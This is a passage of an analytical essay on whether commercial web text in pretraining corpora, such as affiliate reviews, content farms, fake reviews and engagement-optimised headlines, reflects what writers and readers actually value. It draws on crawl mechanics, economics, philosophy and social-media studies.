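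Publishers also have some influence over what gets crawled. About 4 billion of the candidate addresses for one crawl came from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. Publishers who work on their search ranking are likely to keep a good sitemap, while a neglected personal site may not have one.

Common Crawl also misses significant parts of the web, such as social media, because it obeys robots.txt, the file that sets which pages of a site crawlers may visit. Nagel gives the example of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose default rules exclude pages of user comments. If other sites do the same, the archive will contain articles that writers were paid for but not readers' unpaid comments, which would raise the commercial share of a corpus built from it.

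### Whether bought links could change the selection

Common Crawl scores domains in a way that makes crude link spam ineffective. Suppose a new headphones site gets links from 10,000 junk domains that no other site links to. Each junk domain adds 1 to the site's score because it is one link away, for a total of 10,000. A well-connected domain scores in the millions.

One link from a respected magazine raises a site's score far more. In an invented example, 1 million domains can reach the magazine through one link, 10 million need two links and 20 million need three. The magazine's score is 1 million + 10 million ÷ 2 + 20 million ÷ 3, or about 12.7 million. If the headphones site buys a link from the magazine, all of those domains can reach the site with one more link. The site then scores 1 million ÷ 2 + 10 million ÷ 3 + 20 million ÷ 4, or about 8.8 million, which is 70% of the magazine's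 score.

So large numbers of worthless links do little to raise a site's harmonic centrality, but a good paid link can still raise it. A second link from a similar magazine would add much less, since most domains would already be about as close to the site as they could get.

A higher score helps a publisher only if it has more pages than its budget allows. An affiliate site with 300 reviews already fits within the lowest limit, but a content farm with 200,000 articles could gain a lot. It could gain even more by renting a section of a magazine's site, because the budget applies to the whole domain. Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were the most common kind of site to newly enter Google's top results. They took this as a hint that adding a low-quality review section is profitable. They also found that some spam domains, such as socialmoms.com, had quite likely been legitimate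 sites before being sold or hijacked. Such a domain would keep its incoming links, and therefore its centrality, at least until other sites removed those links.

Common Crawl does look for the worst spammers. In October 2017 its crawler ran into the spam network described at the start of this section and fetched 56 million pages from it. Nagel's method for detecting such networks assumes that a domain few sites link to should not have half a million subdomains. He multiplies a domain's rank by its number of known subdomains and treats an exceptionally high product as a warning. The domain 6suqmv2.site ranked about 34 millionth and had nearly a million subdomains. The blogging service blogspot.com had over 5 million but ranked 24th, so its product was far smaller. The test works well for machine-generated networks, but it can't catch a magazine with a rented review section, because the site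 looks like any other magazine's.

None of this shows how often bought links affect the archive. Most people who buy links presumably want to rank higher on Google, and any extra pages in Common Crawl are a side effect, though one that favours publishers with a marketing budget.

### Machine-written articles and text for chatbots

Bevendorff's team collected their last results in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They describe some highly ranked pages as possibly AI-generated, but their evidence was indirect. Review pages with affiliate links repeated words more than other pages, and over the year the vocabulary in the results became more repetitive on every search engine they studied. Both language models and freelancers working from a template can produce repetitive text. The team measured repetition by dividing the number of different words by the total number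 of words, a ratio that also tends to fall as a text gets longer. We therefore can't use their study to estimate how much commercial text machines wrote in 2023 or how much they write now.

The falling cost of writing is a good economic reason to expect more commercial text. Suppose, with invented figures, that an article earns one cent per visit. A publisher that pays a freelancer $20 for the article needs 2,000 visits to break even, but one that pays ten cents to have a model write it needs only ten. Subjects too obscure to justify a freelancer's fee then become profitable. For example, very few people search for the best anvil, and few blacksmiths write about anvils for pleasure. A small number of machine-written reviews could therefore dominate that subject in a corpus while barely changing the overall commercial share.

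Counts of machine-written articles usually rely on a detector, and a company that sells detectors, writing software or SEO advice has an interest in a startling result. Detector errors can also distort an unbiased count. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If machines wrote 2% of the pages, it will flag 6.7%, more than three times the true share. If they wrote half, it will flag 47.5%. A rise from 2% to half is twenty-five-fold, but the flagged share would rise only sevenfold, so the same detector can exaggerate the level of machine writing while understating its growth. Anyone can estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on Common Crawl's archived pages from 2015, when language models wrote almost nothing on the web.

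Model-written text can also make up a smaller share of a corpus than of new articles, because a corpus includes older pages. Common Crawl made 89 of the 101 crawls in Essential-Web in 2022 or earlier, and only 12 in 2023 and 2024. Even if models had written half of everything published in those last two years, they would have written much less than half of the corpus. Developers who rely mainly on crawls from 2025 and 2026 have less older text to dilute what models wrote.

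Some publishers now write for chatbots as well as search engines. A chatbot might recommend the Corvane 3 headphones because its developers trained it on pages that praise them, or because it found such a page while searching the web to answer a question. Only the first depends on the pretraining corpus, but a single page can influence chatbots in both ways.

Common Crawl has encouraged interest in the first route. A researcher named Metehan wondered why AI systems recommend certain domains so often, and Common Crawl answered in a blog post that the explanation was in its own link rankings. This claim deserves some scepticism, because well-linked domains also tend to be famous, rank well in search and be quoted by other sites, and any of these could explain the recommendations without the crawl playing a part. The post also promotes Common Crawl's own data.

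Marketers can act on this explanation whether or not it is right. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) announced a lookup tool that lets anyone follow a domain's harmonic centrality over time. A publisher who buys a link can now check whether this score, which sets its crawl budget, went up. Researchers will find the resulting text harder to count than affiliate reviews because it needs no commission link, since the maker of the Corvane 3 profits if a chatbot just mentions the name.

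## Whether authors endorse the preferences they are paid to voice

In 2008 a young journalist began writing for Demand Media, the company behind eHow and other content farms. One of her articles explained how to wear a sweater vest, and another how to massage a stressed dog. Hiar (2010) reports in *Writers Explain What It's Like Toiling on the Content Farm* that the journalist would never willingly wear a sweater vest and had never owned a dog.

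The article on sweater vests expresses a preference for wearing them well, which its writer didn't share. Demand Media presumably had no opinion about them either and wanted visits it could sell to advertisers. The preference a text expresses, the preference its writer holds and the interest of whoever pays for it can therefore all differ. In a private diary, the first two usually match and nobody pays the writer.

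The writer's preference matters because the simplest way to learn values from text is to assume that people mostly praise what they like. If a writer would have praised the product whether or not she liked it, her text can still be evidence about values, but only indirectly, for example because her employer knows what customers enjoy.

### Insincere praise

Someone who sincerely says she loves her headphones tells a listener about both the headphones and herself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt points out in *On Bullshit* that a lie can therefore deceive twice. If a man lies about the money in his pocket, his listener forms one false belief about what is in the pocket and another about what the man thinks is in it.

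Frankfurt distinguishes the liar from the bullshitter. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he wants people to believe something else, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true, and hides this indifference from his audience. Frankfurt says advertising, public relations and politics are full of classic examples. He adds that bullshit can be the work of careful craftsmen who use market research and psychological testing to get every word right.

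Bullshit can also be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy and is defective only because of how it was made. If the headphones article calls the new model "worth the upgrade", most owners might agree, but the sentence is still poor evidence of the writer's preference if she would have written it whatever she thought.

One objection is that many advertisers care a great deal about truth, since their lawyers check every claim. Frankfurt's account still covers these advertisers, because his bullshitter pays attention to facts when they affect what he can get away with. But the account describes a writer's state of mind, and a copywriter who loves the headphones might write the same advertisement as a colleague who has never worn them.

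Readers also don't always assume that a slogan expresses its writer's own opinion. Frankfurt describes "bull sessions", conversations in which people try out opinions that nobody assumes they hold. He doesn't count these as bullshit, because the participants aren't pretending to mean what they say. A billboard reading "Hear every breath" is similar, since people know that billboards are advertisements. A fake customer review is different because its writer pretends to be a customer giving a sincere opinion. In a pretraining corpus, however, the slogan may appear without the billboard, and a model then has to work out from the words alone that the writer wasn't expressing a personal view.

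The law makes a related distinction between puffery and specific factual claims. Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, such as "the best headphones in the world". Courts generally tolerate it but hold sellers to factual claims, such as a weight or a battery life. Sellers therefore have the most freedom in sentences that express preferences, such as "you deserve better sound".

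### What praise shows about the writer

The earlier calculation about headphones asked whether owners stand by an upgrade. The same method works for whether the writer likes the product. By Bayes' rule,

P(likes | praise) = P(praise | likes) × P(likes) ÷ P(praise)

where P(praise) counts praise from writers who like the product and from those who don't. Suppose a learner starts at 0.5. An unpaid reviewer praises a product with probability 0.9 if she likes it and 0.2 if she doesn't, perhaps out of politeness. Her praise moves the learner to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. A paid reviewer praises it with probability 0.95 if she likes it and 0.9 if she doesn't, so her praise moves the learner to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45), or about 0.51.

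The paid reviewer is slightly more likely than the unpaid one to praise a product she likes, but she is also very likely to praise a product she doesn't like, so her praise is very weak evidence that she likes it. The strength of the evidence depends on the probability that a reviewer praises a product she likes divided by the probability that she praises one she doesn't. This ratio is 4.5 for the unpaid reviewer and about 1.06 for the paid one.

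On these figures, the learner can infer much more from a paid reviewer's failure to praise a product than from her praise. She fails to praise it 5% of the time if she likes it and 10% of the time if she doesn't, so a failure to praise lowers the probability that she likes it from 50% to 33%. A complaint in a commercial text may therefore deserve more attention than the compliments around it, unless the publisher added a harmless complaint to look balanced.

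Payment also doesn't affect every judgement in a review equally. If a shop pays the same commission on ten pairs of headphones, the reviewer has a financial reason to recommend buying a pair, but not to prefer one to another. Her ranking could be as sincere as a hobbyist's, even if her advice to buy isn't.

These probabilities are invented, and the conclusion depends mostly on the 0.9 chance that a paid writer praises something she doesn't like. That chance would be much lower for a reviewer who turns down bad products, and it can get close to 1 in the market for fake reviews.

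### Five stars for a refund

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and receives a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, although the same people often belonged to several groups.

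Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants identified roughly 1,500 products from selected posts in these groups. The researchers then tracked the products' reviews, prices and sales on Amazon. The products didn't look suspicious when they first appeared in the groups, averaging 4.4 stars compared with 4.2 for competing products.

A reviewer who must give five stars to get her money back is almost as likely to do so if she dislikes the product as if she likes it, so her rating is weak evidence of her preference. In many cases, according to He and colleagues, the reviewer hadn't used the product or even opened it, so she had no preference about it to misreport and only wanted the refund.

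Sellers make these paid reviews hard to recognise by recruiting people in the United States who have reviewed products before, asking them to wait about ten days before reviewing, and encouraging long reviews with photographs. Because the reviewers actually buy the product, Amazon marks their reviews as verified purchases.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products. The deleted reviews were longer than those it kept, had nearly twice as many photographs, and were slightly more likely to be verified purchases (98% against 96%). Deletion doesn't prove that a review was fake, but the pattern suggests that a filter that selects long, detailed reviews from verified buyers could favour fakes. Amazon took a median of 53 days and an average of more than 100 to delete the reviews, so a crawler could have collected them before they were removed.

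### How often writers disclose a commission

A learner could discount paid praise if writers reliably said who was paying them. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, measured how often this happened on YouTube and Pinterest. They generated random prefixes of video and post identifiers and collected whatever matched, which avoids the bias towards popular content that comes from following recommendations. They collected 515,999 videos and about 2.1 million Pinterest posts in August and September 2017. They identified affiliate links much as Bevendorff's team later did, using patterns from 33 companies.

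An affiliate link appeared in 0.67% of the videos and 0.85% of the posts. Of those, 10.49% of the videos and 7.03% of the posts disclosed the affiliate relationship in the description. Most disclosures were short, such as "(aff link)", and some only asked viewers to support the channel. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, wants creators to explain that they earn a commission, but only 1.82% of the affiliate videos and 2.43% of the affiliate posts did so.

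The true rates were probably somewhat higher. Mathur and colleagues looked for disclosures only in English descriptions, which 64.8% of the affiliate videos had, but they appear to have calculated the percentages over affiliate videos in all languages. If so, about 16% of the videos with English descriptions had a disclosure. They also checked only 20 videos for spoken or on-screen disclosures and found none. Disclosure habits may have changed since 2017, and may differ between people who write review articles and people who make videos.

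When paid reviewers rarely disclose, praise without a disclosure is harder to interpret. Suppose half of all reviews earn a commission and writers disclose it in 10% of those cases. The absence of a disclosure then lowers the probability that a review is paid only from 50% to 47%. With the earlier figures for paid and unpaid reviewers, praise without a disclosure raises a learner's estimate of the probability that the writer likes the product from 50% to about 63%. If every paid reviewer disclosed, it would raise the estimate to 82%.

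Disclosures also help only if the reader understands them. In an experiment with 1,791 participants, Mathur and colleagues found that a full explanation made people better at recognising the advertisement on Pinterest, though not on YouTube. The shorter disclosures did little unless the researchers pointed them out, and even then were about half as effective as the explanations. A language model might do better with "(aff link)", since its training data probably includes many pages that explain the term.

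### Articles written from a list of titles

Content-farm writers usually have no particular product to praise, but somebody else still decides what they appear to care about. *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (Mangalindan, 2011) describes how Demand Media used algorithms to generate assignments from what people searched for. The company commissioned an article only if it expected the revenue to cover the cost, according to Nieman Lab's encyclopedia entry *Demand Media*. Writers then picked titles from a list.

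These writers often picked titles they could finish quickly. Hiar's journalist chose anything she could write fast, and hoped nobody would follow her advice on making gin at home because it might poison them. Another of Hiar's interviewees, an adjunct professor, earned about $15 an article and forced himself to finish at least three an hour for three hours a day, or about $135 a day. He used a pen name, and the journalist was credited only as "an eHow Contributing Writer".

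The company also shaped the tone of the articles. In *My Summer on the Content Farm*, Collins describes editing three of them for $3.50 each before she stopped. Under the company's guidelines, she had to cut fluff and begin as many sentences as possible with vivid, actionable verbs. So the brisk confidence of an eHow article came partly from these rules, whatever the writer thought.

Some people liked the work. *The Writing Life* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) called it "weirdly addictive", and some commenters on Hiar's article accused him of choosing disgruntled writers. Another commenter, who had a doctorate in art history, was earning about $100 a day from Demand Media and didn't want to go back to smashing concrete walls for a living. These accounts come from a handful of self-selected people, mostly from one company around 2010, so they can't show how many content-farm writers were sincere.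 Enjoying a job is also different from sharing the preferences in the text. The Los Angeles Times writer liked being able to turn out 400 words on truck driving schools, but that is little evidence of what she thought of the schools.

The titles may be better evidence of human interests than the articles. If thousands of people search for how to calm a stressed dog, many of them presumably care about a dog, even if the article's writer has never owned one.

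### Whether repeat custom makes advertising honest

Economists make a good case that the copywriter's opinion may not matter, since a seller who wants customers to come back has reason to advertise things they will like. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) developed this argument by separating search qualities, which buyers can check before they pay (the style of a dress), from experience qualities, which they discover afterwards (the taste of tinned tuna).

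A seller gains little by lying about a search quality, because the buyer will notice before paying. Buyers discover a lie about an experience quality only after using the product, and their main power is to refuse to buy it again. Nelson thinks this is enough to keep sellers honest about what a product is for. If an advertisement for Pepto-Bismol attracts people with upset stomachs, its maker does best to sell them a stomach remedy. But he concedes that calling it the "most soothing" remedy conveys no information, since the maker would have reason to say so even if it were the least soothing.

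His solution is that buyers learn from the fact that a brand advertises at all. Suppose a coffee company spends £5 on advertising to attract each new buyer and earns £1 per jar before that cost. If the coffee is good, the buyer eventually buys 20 jars and the company makes £15. If it is bad, she buys one jar and the company loses £4. Heavy advertising is then evidence of good coffee, regardless of the advertisements' content. Milgrom and Roberts (1984) built a formal model of this idea for newly introduced products, in which repeat purchases are crucial.

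In three issues of *Life* from March 1972, Nelson found six brands claiming to be the largest in their class and none advertising a lower rank. This fits his theory that the biggest sellers offer the best value, but most other theories would also predict that companies boast about coming first. Ekelund, Mixon and Ressler (1995), in *Advertising and information*, found some support for the view that advertising provides information in Yellow Pages advertisements from six American cities.

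If Nelson is right, a corpus full of coffee advertisements contains indirect evidence of what coffee drinkers like, even if none of the copywriters drink coffee. The argument works best for cheap products that people buy often and can judge for themselves, although people also keep buying things they wish they didn't want, such as cigarettes.

The argument is weaker for headphones. If the first sale earns £40 and attracting the buyer costs £5, advertising pays even if she never returns. A company that depends on its reputation still has something to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, show that higher prices can help keep sellers honest, roughly because a seller who earns a good margin on future sales doesn't want to lose them. The argument fails for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. For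 example, a person who takes a vitamin pill and stays healthy can't easily tell whether the pill helped.

Many commercial texts also come from people who don't depend on the product's repeat customers. An affiliate publisher usually keeps its commission unless the buyer returns the product. A review site with loyal readers has reason to protect their trust, but a site whose visitors arrive once from a search engine has much less, and a disposable site has almost none. Most of the spam sites that Bevendorff and colleagues found in search results had stopped working by the end of their year-long study, so disappointed readers could not have hurt them by staying away.

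Fake reviews provide a direct test of Nelson's reasoning, because a good new product could in theory use them to win its first customers. He and colleagues worked out when they pay. Let λ be the seller's margin, the share of the price left after production costs. For products on which Amazon takes 8%, the number of extra genuine sales needed to cover one fake review is

(1.175 − λ) ÷ (λ − 0.08)

The 1.175 covers the refunded price, sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's share. A $25 product that costs $15 to make has a margin of 0.4 and needs about 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of a fake review. If the product costs $20 to make, the margin is 0.2 and it needs about 8.1. If the product that is cheaper to make is also worse, its seller has more to gain from each fake review.

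The products' later ratings support the same conclusion. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, average ratings fell below their level when recruitment began, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruitment began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Some buyers may have given one star to correct an inflated average, so the ratings don't measure quality exactly. But if sellers had been recruiting reviewers to introduce good products, the later ratings should have been higher.

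Even where Nelson's argument holds, it may not help a language model much, because the information he describes comes from how much a company spends, which the text of an advertisement doesn't show. A model might treat repetition as a rough sign of spending, but developers usually remove duplicate pages before training. This can remove most of the evidence that a remedy's maker paid to repeat the claim that it is the most soothing, even though the claim itself stays in the corpus.

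## Whether readers endorse what attracts their attention

A defender of commercial text can admit that its writers are often insincere and still claim that it reflects its readers. Publishers keep the wording that brings clicks and sales and drop the rest, so what survives must appeal to somebody. In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, the philosopher Robert Arrington (1982) quotes a version of this argument from *Business Week*, which saw little sinister in a science that teaches that "you get along with people by giving them what they want". As proof, businesses point out that customers buy the products and often come back.

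The argument has three steps:

1. If a commercial text survives, readers respond to it by clicking or buying.
2. If readers respond to it, they prefer what it offers.
3. If they prefer what it offers, they endorse that preference.

All three steps are sometimes true, but each can fail, and a learner that reads values off surviving text needs all of them.

### From survival to response

When a text costs money to keep in use, its survival is more reliable evidence that readers responded to it. A company that pays for an advertisement every week has a reason to withdraw it if nobody buys the product. A web page costs almost nothing to leave online, so an affiliate review that never earned any money can stay there for years, and a crawler can copy it like any other page.

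Even when publishers select text by its results, those results may come from very few people. Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 and known for clickbait, tested several headlines for the same story by showing them to randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, after filtering. The tests compared 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had shown more than 205 million times in total. Because the headlines in each test belonged to the same story, the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the news.

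In relative terms, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of an average-length headline by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so a negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. An editor who always publishes the winner will choose the gloomier headline because of those three clicks, even though more than 9,800 of the 10,000 showings ended without a click either way. A corpus then contains the winning headline but no record of how small its lead was.

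Features other than negativity also affected clicks. In one trial, two headlines each contained one negative word, but the one saying that a child's answer "crushed" the writer got a click rate of 1.10%, while the one calling her comments "troubling" got 0.66%. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, and words expressing joy or fear reduced them. Anger words made no clear difference, but in an exploratory analysis, the combination of emotions that the researchers classed as outrage was associated with more clicks. Each standard-deviation increase in the share of moral language in a headline reduced clicks by about 2.4%. Selecting headlines by clicks may therefore have discouraged some of the wording from which a model could learn most directly about values.

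These tests are strong evidence that competition for clicks can push a publisher toward wording it didn't intend, since Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet. They don't show how much this has changed the web. Positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in the headlines Upworthy tested (2.83% of words against 2.62%), so its writers weren't choosing words only to get clicks.

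The tests also don't show that people prefer bad news. A reader clicks before she has read the story, so her click mostly shows that the headline made her curious. Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt afterwards, and the archive has no data on individuals to show whether they were glad they clicked. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* cites research linking negative news to sadness, anger, stress and anxiety. But a report on a famine might sadden a reader who is still glad she read it, so feeling bad doesn't show whether she endorses her choice.

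Upworthy's later stories drew fewer clicks, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new. Part of the explanation may be, as a defender could argue, that readers eventually stop rewarding headlines that let them down. But Facebook also changed its algorithm in response to Upworthy's methods, and other publishers imitated them.

### What it takes to endorse a preference

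In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of what it means to endorse a desire. He distinguished first-order desires to do something, such as smoke, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper give the example of a smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke. She has the desire to smoke but doesn't endorse it.

Frankfurt also compared three kinds of drug addict, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to be rid of the craving. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy with it. A "wanton" has no view about which of his desires should move him. All three may buy the drug equally often, so a sale can show that a person had a desire without showing that she endorsed it.

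A person's approval of their own desire may rest on a mistake, so we also need to ask what they would want if they were better informed. Suppose a woman takes a vitamin pill every day, is glad that she wants to, and believes that it prevents colds. If it doesn't, and preventing colds was all she wanted from it, she would presumably stop wanting to take it once she found out.

The philosopher David Braybrooke argued, as Arrington recounts, that consumers might want something quite different if they had more objective information, less confused values and more options, so their present wants may owe more to advertising than to their real inclinations. Arrington replies that this argument is empty, because our desire for shelter isn't suspect just because we wouldn't want shelter if we lived in a tropical paradise.

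Arrington's reply works against the idea that a desire is suspect whenever different circumstances would change it, but not against the vitamin case. Moving to a tropical island changes what would be good for a person, while learning that the pills don't work only corrects her view of what is good for her now. Arrington's own account of rational desire helps distinguish these cases. He says that nobody can know every fact about a product, and that information is relevant if it shows how a person's prior desires may be satisfied.

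An endorsed preference is one that a person would want to keep and act on after learning the facts that bear on her other aims. Suppose the owner of new headphones finds in a blind test that she can't tell them from her old pair. She probably no longer endorses the upgrade if she bought them for the sound, but the test doesn't matter if she bought them because they are beautiful.

### How engagement can rise while readers lose

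A host may conclude that a guest who finishes a bowl of crisps wants more, even though she is hoping somebody will take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a similar example to introduce a mathematical model of people whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences. They had social media platforms in mind, but the model also fits a content farm that ends each article with a link to the next.

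The model divides a reader into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and it measures her benefit by the reflective part's judgement. She reads one article after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value she gets from an article while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each article, that she still wants more.
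- p is the probability that an article hooks her impulsive part, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to.

While she is interested, she reads 1/(1 − q) articles on average and gains v − W from each. Once her interest runs out, further articles give her nothing and each costs her W. She can leave only when an article fails to hook her, which on average takes another p/(1 − p) articles. Adding the two phases gives

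articles read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reader knows what net benefit to expect on average, and she stays away if it is negative. The table uses invented values of v = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and varies only how well the articles hook her.

| Probability of a hook (p) | Articles read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 1 |
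| 3/4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A publisher who sees only how much she reads will keep adding hooks until p reaches 3/4, where she reads the most and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only p can change, the value that maximises reading always leaves the reader with zero benefit. If the hooks get slightly stronger, she stops using the site, which might surprise a publisher who had watched her reading increase with every change.

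The publisher could also have got her to read eight articles by making them interesting for longer. With no hooks and q raised to 0.875, she reads eight articles on average and gains 4.8. The traffic figures are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether she gained 4.8 or nothing.

Hooks aren't always bad for readers, since a gripping article may also be a better one. Suppose each article's value to a reader rises with p, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. As p goes from 0 to 1/2, her net benefit increases from 3 to 4, and she reads six articles instead of five. Beyond that point she keeps reading more, but her net benefit falls. When p is about 0.87, she reads more than eleven articles and her net benefit is zero. Her clicks are therefore a good guide to what she wants only until p reaches 1/2.

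Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that tries to make its users happy and errs only in treating what they do as what they want. The model is a serious problem for inferring readers' preferences from their responses because it shows how the inference can fail even when the publisher isn't greedy. A language model trained on the surviving articles has even less evidence than the platform, since its training data include the wording but not the reading times.

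The model shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often. It also supports the defender on one point, because its reader correctly predicts her average benefit and so never keeps returning to a site that leaves her worse off overall. That assumption is plausible for a site she knows well, but much less so for one she reaches once through a search engine.

### What people react to and what they say they want

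Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for a gap between what engages Twitter users and what they want to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The users then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

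Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the most recent ones, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. That second gap is real but small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the recent set would be rated higher than one from the algorithm's set about 55% of the time. The algorithm's tweets also sounded angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 for political tweets) and expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24).

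So the audit partly supports the defender. Overall, selecting for engagement gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted, but it didn't for politics, where a tweet can provoke a reaction from someone who would rather not have seen it.

People don't always endorse what they say they want, either. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side was about the same. A user might disown that pattern if somebody pointed it out. A survey answer is probably closer to endorsement than a click, but it is still a quick judgement made without new information.

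In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared posts on the same platform, now called X, with users' broader values. They recruited 715 American users in 2024 and used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal achievement. The values in posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own values. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

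How well engagement reflects users' values seems to depend on the kind of engagement. Likes and reposts matched users' stated values in both parties, while replies matched them much less and, for Democrats, ran slightly against them. This makes sense, since people often reply to disagree. X has at times weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, which could explain why its feed departs from users' values. But Epstein and colleagues analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. They report that 6.8% of engagement consists of replies, which would be about 65 replies in this sample, so the explanation needs testing on a larger one.

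Both studies concern how a platform selects posts, and most people who post aren't paid for it. Milli's team excluded advertisements, and Common Crawl misses much of social media. The studies therefore provide little direct evidence about the sales pages in a corpus. They are useful here mainly because they show that inferring preferences from responses can fail in practice as well as in a mathematical model, and that it fails more for some responses than for others. Buying is probably better evidence of preference than replying or clicking, because the buyer spends money.

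### Wants that sellers create

A purchase may also fail to show what people value if the seller created the want. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known version of this objection in "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for goods such as silk shirts or kitchenware. If the man had no part in this, it would make sense to find him the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and every effort to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether the answer was "more goods or fewer demons".

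Galbraith thought that producers make both a product and, largely through advertising, the desire for it. He concluded that satisfying such wants can't be very urgent. If he is right, the argument that advertisements reflect their readers because they survive is close to circular. An advertisement survives because it creates a want, and defenders of the argument then cite that want as proof.

In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), the economist Friedrich Hayek agreed that people wouldn't have most of their wants if others didn't produce the things that satisfy them, but replied that this is true of nearly everything beyond food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, and Hayek didn't develop his taste for Jane Austen on his own. Schools teach children to like poetry, and we don't think this makes poetry worthless. He concluded that a want isn't unimportant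 just because other people gave rise to it.

Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. He argued that each producer tries to influence consumers, but so do its competitors, and consumers can still choose between their offers and learn from one another's experience.

Hayek's reply about origins seems right, since almost any human value would fail a test that required it to be innate. His point about competition is weaker. Rival headphone makers offset some of each other's influence over which pair a person buys, but they all encourage her to buy headphones. His reply also argues only against dismissing all produced wants. He admits that people are often persuaded to spend unwisely, so a person could still have a particular want that she would reject.

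### When a produced want is still endorsed

Arrington accepts Hayek's point and uses Frankfurt's second-order desires to sort the wants that advertising produces. He disowns a desire for A-1 Steak Sauce that he picked up from a repetitive commercial. But he says he fully accepts most of the desires he gets from advertising. The most vivid evidence, he says, is that he often buys the same product again "without regret or remorse". On this view, such desires are his own even though a commercial caused them.

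Arrington also denies that advertisers usually control their customers. On his account, to control someone, one must intend her to act in a certain way, cause her to do so, and intend to ensure that every necessary condition for the act is in place. Advertisers normally rely on desires customers already have, such as a wish to look young, and link a product to them. Arrington thinks customers often buy a product for a feeling and get that feeling. Someone who buys a fashionable shirt to feel well dressed may be fully satisfied, even if the fabric is ordinary.

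Roger Crisp answered Arrington in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), arguing that persuasive advertising overrides people's autonomy because it manipulates them without their knowledge and for no good reason. In his view, it causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision, which he considers necessary for autonomy.

Arrington and Crisp partly address different questions. Crisp writes about how a desire forms, while endorsement concerns what a person thinks of the desire once she has it. A man could acquire a taste for a drink through an advertisement he barely noticed, find out how this happened, and decide he is glad. The advertiser may have wronged him, but he now endorses the preference.

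Crisp's objection is more damaging to Arrington's evidence. If people don't know that something has influenced them, they may never ask whether they stand by the result, so their lack of regret may only show that they haven't thought about it. Advertising can also try to shape the approval itself. "You deserve better sound" encourages a reader to want headphones and to feel good about wanting them, so even her second-order desires may come partly from the advertiser.

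A person can therefore still endorse a produced want, if she would keep it after learning how she got it and whether the product does what she wants. A pupil who learned to love poetry at school will usually pass this test, as will many people who discovered headphones through an advertisement and have enjoyed music on them for years. A reader who upgraded because a review convinced her that her old pair was inadequate may not, if she learns that the reviewer earned a commission and had never compared the two pairs.

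Purchases without regret are evidence of value, and there are a great many of them, but the strength of the evidence depends on the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people who endorse their taste for a brand of coffee buy it again, compared with 10% of those who don't. If the probability that a buyer endorses the taste starts at 50%, a repeat purchase raises it to about 89%. If 90% of smokers buy another packet whether or not they wish they could stop, a repeat purchase leaves the probability of endorsement at 50%.

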